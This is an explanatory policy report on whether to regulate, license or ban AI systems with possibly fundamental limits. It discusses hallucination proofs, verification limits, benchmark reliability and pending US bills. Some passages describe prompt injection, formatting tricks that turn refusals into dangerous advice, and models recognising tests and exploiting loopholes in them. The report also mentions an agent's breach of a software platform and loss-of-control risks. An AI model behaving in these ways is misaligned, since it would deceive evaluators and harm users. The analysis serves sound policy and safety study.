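# Regulating or prohibiting AI whose limits may be built into its design

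## Regulation, licensing and prohibition: the choice explained

Governments can limit the harm from artificial intelligence (AI) by making companies pay for damage, restricting how people use a system, requiring a licence before a company releases one, or banning some systems altogether. Regulators can order the makers of most defective products to remove the defect, but this may not be possible for some defects of current AI systems. Nobody can fully explain how these systems produce their outputs, rule out errors or prove that the systems will follow instructions, and these limits may result from their basic design. If so, no company could comply with an order to remove them. Lawmakers would then have to either find rules that work despite the defects or stop companies from building or selling the systems.

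### How developers make and use a large model

The dispute concerns general-purpose models, which can write text, generate images, program and operate a computer, whereas older AI did a single job. Each model is a neural network, made of layers of small processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Programmers train the network on examples rather than writing its rules. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights or parameters. The weights store what the model has learned, but interpreting them is difficult even for the people who trained it.

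An architecture is the basic design of an AI system, for example a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Most leading models use one called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most, such as the words that carry the meaning of a sentence. A limit is fundamental if more effort, data or testing cannot remove it while the architecture stays the same. If a new architecture lacks the limit, a statute written around the old architecture would restrain systems for a fault they do not have.

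The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it broad general knowledge. They then fine-tune the model by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Fine-tuning takes less computation than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Finally, developers add other software, such as filters for harmful content, web access, and tools that turn the model into an "agent" able to plan and act with little supervision.

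Deployment makes the finished system available to customers or the public. A developer can also use a model internally, for instance in its own AI research, before releasing it or without ever releasing it, and outsiders know especially little about this use. Some developers publish a model's weights. Anyone can download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it.

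Over the past decade, AI progress came largely from scaling, which means using more computation, data and parameters. The computation used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year, and by late 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Computing alone cost roughly $500 million for a training run of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached. Because training computation is so expensive and easy to count, it suits a compute threshold, an amount above which a legal duty or ban applies.

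That measure has become a somewhat less reliable guide to what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from fine-tuning and from extra computation while the model is answering. Developers can also train a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", giving it much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. Abilities also don't always grow in step with size. For example, models' skill at adding large numbers jumped once users prompted them to work step by step.

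### Three claims under one name

The claim that AI has a fundamental limit may be about capability (it cannot do a task), reliability (it sometimes fails at the task unpredictably) or controllability (nobody can show it will obey). These three claims point towards different laws.

A limit on what AI can do is a reason not to ban it. If the present architecture can never produce superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in most cognitive tasks), a law against superintelligence forbids something that will not exist, and the state still pays for inspections. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea, and they warn that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The weakness of this argument is that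 claims about what AI cannot do can become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, listed independent work on multi-day projects and mathematics that needs new insight among the things most experts thought AI could not do. A year later the Associated Press, in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, described frontier models as expertly solving complex, multistep problems on their own.

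Unreliable systems usually do the task correctly but sometimes fail. Leading models pass medical examinations, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Adding irrelevant information to a maths problem can also sharply lower a model's accuracy. Such failures have become rarer, but no combination of methods yet gives the reliability that critical fields require, and developers often cannot predict where the next failure will occur. This is mostly an argument about which uses to restrict, because an error rate that is acceptable to a novelist may be too high for a pharmacy.

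Controllability is a separate worry, because a system might competently pursue something other than what its operators want. According to the same assessment, humans would lose control only if a system could undermine oversight, tended to use that ability harmfully, and was deployed where it had the opportunity. In its judgment, current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Experts disagree about the future. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that systems with these capabilities will never arise or that monitoring will catch them. Models have become better at recognising when they are in a test and at finding loopholes in it, so good behaviour under test is now weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

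The case for prohibition is strongest when tests cannot show that an AI system will stay under control, because regulators normally rely on tests to grant permission and would have no sound basis for granting it without that evidence. Damages and recalls cannot remedy an irreversible loss of control. But the argument holds only if the architecture can reach dangerous capability and cannot yield good evidence of obedience. A weak system would be only a nuisance even if nobody could prove it obedient, and a powerful one could be licensed if there were solid evidence of control. A lack of proof that a system will obey does not show that it will disobey, so much of the dispute is over whether the burden of proof should fall on the developer who wants to proceed or the state that wants to stop it.

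### Seven instruments and one chatbot

A health company might use another developer's general-purpose model to build a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The chatbot is usually right, but it sometimes invents a dose or a drug interaction in the same confident tone. The company can make these errors rarer, but not eliminate them, by connecting the chatbot to a database of checked medical texts. The law could respond in seven ways, listed below from mildest to strictest.

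| Instrument | What it would require for the chatbot | Can it launch with the defect? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Whoever the law holds responsible compensates a patient injured by an invented dose | Yes |
| Disclosure | The company publishes its test results and reports serious incidents | Yes |
| Rules on uses | A pharmacist approves every answer about doses, or the chatbot gives none | Yes, within the permitted uses |
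| Mandatory testing | A qualified tester examines it on clinical questions before launch | Yes, unless the law adds a power to block |
| Licence | A regulator approves it first, and may refuse, attach conditions or withdraw approval | Only if the regulator accepts the remaining errors |
| Conditional limit | It serves a small number of patients until its error rate falls below a stated figure | Yes, up to the ceiling |
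| Prohibition | No company may offer patients medical advice from AI | No |

One advantage of liability is that a court need not understand why the model invented the dose. The court must still decide whether to hold the health company or the developer of the underlying model liable, which becomes harder when several AI agents act together. A discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would put the burden on developers for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

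Disclosure rules suit a period when the dangers are still unclear. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that his company, the AI developer Anthropic, at first asked only for disclosure for this reason, because rules written in 2023 or 2024 could have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Such laws depend heavily on how they define what must be disclosed. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of frontier models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says it is legally uncertain which incidents count, and records that the developer OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for distributing software.

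Mandatory testing and licensing differ most clearly when the agency runs late. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US research organisation, reviewed a framework in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that makes evaluation by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compulsory before release. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. Under a licensing system, the developer would have to wait for approval, however late it came. A power to block falls between the two, because officials can stop a release but the developer can go ahead if they do not act.

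Amodei's June proposal belongs in that middle ground. He compares frontier models to aircraft and wants outside testers to examine them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's accompanying framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An invented drug dose is not one of the four dangers, so a model could pass every test and still misinform patients. Rules for frontier models therefore do not replace rules on medical products.

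A licence may apply to the company as well as to the model. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes Representative Jayapal's charter framework, which borrows from the supervision of national banks. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, smaller ones would apply to a new authority, and all would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would need separate approval before release. The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether the health company in the example would need a charter.

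Conditional limits can restrict the pace of development as well as the number of users. The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capability, and Amodei has since suggested a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successor. Prohibitions also vary in breadth. The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence. Other advanced systems would face a temporary pause and then need federal approval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

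A narrow ban on the chatbot would remove one product, while a ban on training any model that sometimes invents facts would remove every current general-purpose language model, including those that help programmers and translators. A licensing rule can have the same effect as a ban if the regulator demands proof of zero errors and no method can provide it, because no developer could then obtain a licence.

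### Who wants what in December 2026

President Trump favours letting the industry police itself. Anthropic wants binding tests and a power to block, but Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted by the news site Common Dreams. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can absorb failures without drastic controls on the technology. Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to case-by-case regulation because nobody can reliably predict a model's dangers, and they fear that official approval would only legitimise risky development.

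At the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal statute that settled the choice between regulation, licensing and prohibition. A June executive order and a September accord between Trump and leading companies relied on voluntary measures, though Hashim and colleagues say the administration's practice already amounted to approval before release. In June, a government power to block models went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. By December, three serious proposals in Congress included such a power: the SAFE AI Act draft; the MONITOR Act, which would create a full licensing regime; and the FRONTIER Act, which would set no binding federal safety standards. Democrats had won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*),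 but WPXI found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

### Four questions for choosing between them

The choice depends partly on whether the limit is fundamental. If the next model will overcome it, a conditional restriction or a review date fits better than a permanent ban, which would remain after the reason for it had gone. If no model of the same architecture can overcome it, waiting for the developer to improve the model achieves nothing.

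It is easy to verify that a chatbot carries a required warning, but harder to verify that a model is incapable of some dangerous act. Test results depend on the test cases and the wording of the prompts, and failing to elicit an ability does not show that the model lacks it.

The right rule depends on the stage at which the harm arises, and the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, targets the wrong one. Its sponsors were responding to a breach of the software platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A rule on deployment comes early enough for the medical chatbot, because nobody takes a wrong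 dose before launch, but it may come too late for an agent that can do damage from inside the laboratory.

The choice depends partly on whether the state can enforce the rule. A regulator can fine a company with offices and customers in its territory. It has less power over a developer abroad, and Amodei argues against a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Open-weight models are hard to control even at home, because a ban passed after publication has to be enforced against everyone who has already downloaded a copy.

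## Is the limit fundamental? Proofs, persistent defects and limits that fell

A defect that engineers have not yet fixed can look exactly like one that nobody can fix. To separate the two, lawmakers can ask anyone who calls a limit fundamental for four things:

- a proof, as opposed to a record of failed attempts;
- the assumptions behind the proof;
- evidence that the systems companies actually sell meet those assumptions;
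- a reason to think that no change of design would escape the result.

Trigram models, which dominated language modeling in the 1980s and 1990s, show how the test works. They predicted each word from the two words before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives such a model two sentences to finish, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Both sentences stop at "out of", so a trigram model has to treat them alike, and if the two are equally common it will be wrong at least half the time. The proof assumes only the two-word window, which every trigram model has. More training text would not have helped, but the limit disappeared once models could take in the whole sentence.

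People claim that today's models will always invent facts, that nobody can verify the models, that they cannot keep instructions apart from data, and that training cannot fully remove bad behaviour.

### Invented facts

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a minimum rate of hallucination about arbitrary facts, which follow no rule a model could learn, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. Pre-training pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards the model for matching the statistics of its training text.

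The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about a fifth. Similarly, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many facts of the same sort are missing from it. A calibrated model makes statements about those missing facts roughly as often as people do, but it has no information about them. It therefore invents facts at a rate close to, or above, the share of facts that appear once in the training text.

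Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. For this case Kalai and colleagues give the following bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts seen once, w is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model departs from calibration. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. With 100 million training examples, the third subtracts about 1.5 points. A perfectly calibrated model would then give a wrong date at least 18% of the time, even if its training text contained no errors.

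The term δ lowers the minimum as the model departs from calibration, and finished products do depart from it. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which both papers reproduce, show good calibration after pre-training and worse calibration after fine-tuning with rewards. Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. They also find no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, or to invent the titles of books and articles, which usually appear many times in the training text. The bound therefore does not excuse the medical chatbot if it gives the wrong standard dose of a common drug, since thousands of texts repeat the correct one. A drug interaction that only one case report describes is closer to the kind of fact the bound covers.

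The bound's general form also becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, as *Innovation* (2026) notes. Kalai and Vempala avoid this only by also assuming that the probabilities of facts have a certain regularity.

The proof does not depend on the transformer, so a new architecture with the same training goal would have the same minimum. Transformers can avoid that minimum if they are trained differently. The limit therefore comes from a stage of training, and a law regulating the architecture would not address it.

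*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) reaches a broader conclusion by a different argument. It treats a model as a function that answers every question, and counts any incorrect answer as a hallucination. The correct answers may follow any rule that a computer could apply. The paper lists the models, at every stage of their training, alongside all possible questions. It then constructs a rule under which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong, and a variation on the construction makes each of them wrong on infinitely many questions.

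This argument holds for any architecture and any amount of data, but its "truth" is a rule devised to contradict the models, unlike the facts of medicine. The theorem shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but not how often a particular model errs in this one. An infinite set of questions can still be a tiny share of what people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem's conclusion but disputes its practical importance, as its title indicates.

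Xu and colleagues say that a model that refuses to answer does not hallucinate, and that their theorem does not apply to a model that draws on an outside database or other tools, although they consider it an open problem whether such aids can work at scale. They also say that their work does not explain errors on problems within a model's computational reach, which would include looking up a dose. It does explain failures on tasks that need too much computation, such as listing every string of 50 characters from a two-letter alphabet. That list has more than 10¹⁵ entries, and no program can write it out quickly.

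Kalai and colleagues offered a counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program could look up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, do sums on a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else, without ever inventing a fact. They argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have been pre-trained but not refined further, and that they persist in finished products largely because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in their analysis give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average.

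They propose that benchmarks state a penalty for mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. An answer with an even chance of being right would then lose four points on average, and guessing would score better on average than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 90%.

A chatbot that declines most questions, however, is safe but of little use. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Connecting a model to a search engine helps, but when the search finds nothing, the usual grading still rewards guessing. Developers therefore face a trade-off between errors and coverage, and a regulator can require the developer of a medical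 product to accept less coverage.

Recent products still make such errors, at rates that vary with the question. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Three attempts at one obscure question are weak evidence of how often the model errs on others, and the 19% figure for potentially harmful medical answers does not carry over to law or engineering. A statute that set a maximum error rate would therefore also have to specify the questions.

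### Verifying every system, or just one

Proving in advance that a system will never do some forbidden thing is a separate problem. The best-known obstacle is Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have a given behavioral property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

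*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies partly on this theorem, and its appendix reproduces the standard proof. A hypothetical perfect checker for harmful programs illustrates the idea. For any program and input, we can write a new program that silently runs the original on that input, then does something harmful if the original finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when the original finishes, so the checker would reveal whether any program finishes or runs forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

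The theorem rules out a checker that works on every system, but a regulator seldom needs one. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) agree that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always meets a given standard of behaviour. Engineers can still build an unlimited number of systems that provably meet it, by combining proven components in ways that preserve the proofs. Melo and colleagues conclude that safety should be built into the architecture, because adding it afterwards to an arbitrary model gives no such guarantee.

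Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), considers an ordinary neural network, which always finishes because it does a fixed amount of computation for each input. If the inputs have a maximum size, a checker could in principle try them all, so Rice's theorem no longer rules out checking the network. But there are far too many inputs to try in practice. A message of 125 characters takes up 1,000 bits, which allows about 10³⁰¹ different messages.

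AI agents bring back the original difficulty because they run the network in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. They also describe a filter that checks each output against the standard and replaces any that fail with an acceptable reply. A system with this filter meets the standard by construction, however opaque the network inside it is. But someone first has to write the standard in a form that a computer can apply, which is easy if the output must be a number between 0 and 1 but very hard if it must be advice that harms nobody.

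Checking can be slow even when it is possible in principle. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) studies the problem of checking whether any permitted input makes a network produce a specified output, such as a dangerous one. The networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Once a checker knows which units are on, meaning that they pass their number through, the rest is a routine calculation. But 30 units have about a billion possible on-off combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

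Sälzer and Lange proved that this problem is NP-complete, even for networks with a single layer. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody has found a method that solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves the same for networks only four units wide, which may have many layers. Small size alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a network is easy to check.

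In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) draw a pessimistic conclusion from results of this kind. They point out that it is NP-complete even to verify that a language model starts every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input. Yet a company that needed this guarantee could get it without analysing the network, by adding a few lines of ordinary software to capitalise the first letter of each sentence before the user sees the text.

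NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks, so it does not stop engineers from verifying a particular network they designed to be verifiable. Sälzer and Lange show that checking takes a manageable time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. No such shortcut is available for a frontier model. Sälzer and Lange found in 2021 that no known algorithm for the problem scaled to the large networks typical of real applications, and Stanovsky and colleagues still called the verification of large models intractable in 2025.

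A law could reasonably require a proof for a narrow component, such as the part of a medical device that caps the dose, but requiring one for a whole frontier model would, for now, amount to a ban.

### Instructions mixed with data

Conventional software can keep its commands separate from the data they act on, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents it consults as one stream of text. The model can therefore follow text in a stranger's document as if it were an instruction, a weakness known as prompt injection. The medical chatbot might change its advice because of a sentence in a web page it consulted.

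*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, sets out the position of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older weakness in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text to the database separately, but current language models enforce no such separation. The NCSC's researchers wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

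This is an expert judgement about how current models work, and no theorem supports it. The NCSC's wording does not rule out a later design that gives instructions their own protected channel, but nobody has shown that such a design could match the abilities of current models.

In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes rankings of software security risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Two months later, OWASP again ranked it as the top risk for language-model applications (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The few incidents so far suggest that the ranking reflects potential harm more than damage already done. A regulator has good reason to assume that any model now on sale has this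 weakness, but no proof that every future model will.

### Behaviour that training reduces but does not remove

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which makes harmful answers rarer. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, if training leaves any chance of an unwanted behaviour, however small, some input will bring it out. In their proof, making the behaviour rarer only increases the length of the input needed.

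The theorem treats a model's output as a blend of two sources, one well behaved and one badly behaved. It assumes that the bad source makes up some part of the blend, produces text that stays measurably different from the good source's, and behaves badly whatever the input. It also assumes that the model's weights stay fixed during use and that the user can enter as much text as the result requires.

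Wolf and colleagues find it plausible that real models fit this description, because training text comes from many sources, some civil and some abusive, and a model might reflect them as separate components. But they leave it to later research to establish how far real models divide up this way, and there is no natural way to extract such components from a model.

The theorem also would not apply if training removed the behaviour completely, and capping the length of inputs might help in theory. Wolf and colleagues recommend work on methods that steer a model's internal processing while it answers, which their analysis does not cover. Complete removal is hard to achieve because, as Kalai and Vempala note, language models commonly give every string of text at least a tiny probability. But a tiny probability alone does not show that a model contains the separate bad source that the theorem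 requires.

The theorem gives lawmakers less reason to be reassured when a developer reports that harmful answers are extremely rare in ordinary use, because a determined user may still be able to obtain them.

### Limits that fell

Predictions about what AI cannot do have often failed. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the right answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons step by step before it answers, spells the word out and counts reliably, even though it also receives text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. Chunking might seem to be a built-in cause of the error, but it does not make the error unavoidable.

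A larger reversal took place within 2026. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, places an AI system in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it has to work out for itself. Humans can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March, the best frontier model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July (*Claude Opus 5*, July 2026) and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, September 2026).

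On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9%. The 37-point gap reflects a different harness, not progress over time. A harness is the software that tells a model what is happening in the test environment and carries out the model's moves. The foundation obtained the 62.7% with its Standard harness, which does not favour any developer, so this is the score to compare with those of other models. For the 99.9%, it used a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the information Astra keeps in view. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability.

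The March scores showed that language models had failed to solve these environments, but nobody had proved that they could not. A lawmaker who treated 0.50% as a sign of a built-in limit would have been wrong within six months.

The two September scores also make a law harder to draft. A product may not share its model's shortcomings, because developers can add search, calculators, filters or a better harness. A statute that refers to what "a model" can or cannot do should state whether it means the trained network alone or the whole system around it. Greater capability also does not fix the other defects. A system could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3 and still follow an instruction hidden in a document.

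### Proved, persistent and open

By December 2026 the claims about fundamental limits fell into three groups. Some had a proof, though it often established something narrower than the popular version of the claim. Others described defects that had persisted but had not been proved unavoidable, and a few remained undecided.

| Claim | Status | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| A calibrated base model invents some arbitrary facts | Proved | Finished products depart from calibration and can decline to answer |
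| No model is right under every possible rule for the truth | Proved | The proof gives no error rate for the real world |
| No procedure can check the behaviour of every program | Proved | Engineers can still prove that a system designed for the purpose is safe |
| No fast method can check every neural network | Proved, if NP-complete problems have no fast solution | Some individual networks are easy to check |
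| Finished products invent facts | Persistent | Grading that rewards guessing is part of the cause |
| Language models do not separate instructions from data | Persistent | The evidence is expert judgement about current designs |
| Nobody can verify a whole frontier model | Persistent | Known methods do not scale to large networks |
| Some input can bring out any behaviour that training only reduces | Open for real models | The proof requires a blend of good and bad sources |
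| A frontier model could have a design that makes proof practical | Open | Proofs so far cover much simpler systems |

Persistent defects are the hardest to legislate for because nobody knows whether or when they will be fixed. Lawmakers can restrict the affected systems now and require a review if a developer presents a design that removes the defect.

The case for prohibition depends most on whether a frontier model could be designed so that proof is practical. If so, a licensing authority could require proof, and developers would have a reason to build such a model. Otherwise, the authority would have to rely on weaker evidence, mainly test results.

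## Can testing show that a model meets a safety rule?

Regulators would have to rely on test results, which usually come from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that the EU AI Act builds benchmarks into several key provisions. Yet more and more researchers question how benchmarks define what is safe. European rules require a broad risk assessment, but according to *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), the available benchmarks mostly measure performance. A model can also win approval by scoring well on a benchmark that has become too easy. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that the model's real abilities and risks may then differ from those the score implies.

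### A crash test for a talking toy

Stanovsky and colleagues, who work in computer science and law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, doubt that better benchmarks would solve the problem. They start with the example of a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h, which should also withstand one at any lower speed. Engineers can say this without staging the slower crashes because they have a causal theory of how speed, acceleration and the car's construction determine the damage.

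Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has no comparable theory. A network's answer depends on billions of learned correlations, and nobody knows which features of a question will change the answer. A good benchmark score therefore shows how the model handled the benchmark's questions, but doesn't guarantee that it will do as well on the questions it gets after launch.

Stanovsky and colleagues use a children's toy with AI inside as one of their examples. Suppose the maker asks the toy's chatbot 1,000 questions and every answer is suitable. Questions have no measure of difficulty comparable to speed, so nobody can say that the next child's question is easier than the ones in the test. The toy may also have passed for the wrong reason. If it had learned to refuse any question containing the word "knife", it would do well on a test with many questions about knives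 but might still explain what to do with a razor blade. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, and models have repeatedly used shortcuts to solve a benchmark without learning the task behind it.

Stanovsky and colleagues tested how fragile safety scores are. They took 160 harmful requests from AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies, and produced 20 versions of each with the same meaning but different formatting. They gave every version to 11 models and collected 35,200 answers. Changes as small as switching from lower to upper case could turn a refusal into dangerous advice. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between versions, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20.

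All 11 models were much smaller than frontier models, so the figures may not apply to them. The experiment does show that a score from a single format is unreliable. Testers can address this by choosing formats at random, so the result supports wider sampling more than it supports giving up on tests.

Stanovsky and colleagues would have regulators disregard benchmark scores and sort uses into two tiers. Where a malfunction would be too grave, as in medical devices or border control, no AI could act alone. A person would have to oversee and answer for every suggestion, and auditors would examine the system's real outputs. For lower-risk uses, such as games and spam filters, the product would carry a warning like a cigarette packet's, and users would decide whether to accept the risk. The toy in the illustration would get a warning label, which is an awkward fit because the parent would be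 reading about a risk that the child takes.

Under this scheme, the rules stay the same however well a model performs. Regulators would not have to revise them for each new model, but developers would get no credit for making a safer one. Stanovsky and colleagues limit their analysis to malfunctions in use, so their scheme would not cover an agent that does damage during training.

### Medicines that nobody fully understands

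Regulators approve medicines without requiring a complete explanation of how they work. Scientists still cannot fully explain how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness, yet hospitals use them every day. Approval depends on trials with enough patients who resemble the people who will take the drug. By the same statistical reasoning, testing an AI model on a random sample of the questions users will ask can show how often it fails, even if nobody knows why.

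Stanovsky and colleagues reply that when a drug or a car causes harm, scientists correct the theory behind it, whereas AI has no such theory. They cite thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. By their own account, though, US regulators responded by requiring manufacturers to run more rigorous trials and stricter safety tests, and to prove that a drug was safe and effective before selling it. A manufacturer can meet those requirements without fully knowing how its drug works.

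Their stronger reply is that developers keep modifying their models until one passes. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model, and each gives a bad answer 1% of the time. Any one version has about a 5% chance of answering 300 questions without a mistake, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 63%. If the developer reports only that version's result, a mediocre model looks almost faultless. A regulator can guard against this by keeping its questions secret and testing only the version that will go on sale. Stanovsky and colleagues say the problem has appeared even with hidden benchmarks, so the regulator should also replace the questions after each use.

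### Three million trials

Testers can calculate how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The table applies this formula to a service with 1.2 billion uses a week.

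| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Weekly failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,200 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 1 |

The health company with the medical chatbot could pay pharmacists to check 3,000 answers, and if they found no dangerous ones, it could claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. Claiming a rate below one in a million would take three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million if one of them failed. Even at that rate, the service might fail 1,200 times a week. Claiming a rate below one in a billion would take three billion clean trials. That is as many answers as the service gives in two and a half weeks, so evidence on that scale can only come from customers after launch.

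Testers also need a judge to mark the answers. Stanovsky and colleagues used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, in their experiment. A judge that made one mistake in every 1,000 answers would make about 3,000 mistakes in three million trials. A model that failed once in a million trials would produce only about three real failures in the same test, and these would be hard to find among the judge's mistakes.

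The formula also gives every failure the same weight. A company can tolerate 1,200 clumsy answers a week but not 1,200 invented doses, and even a single loss of control may be unacceptable.

### When real use differs from the test

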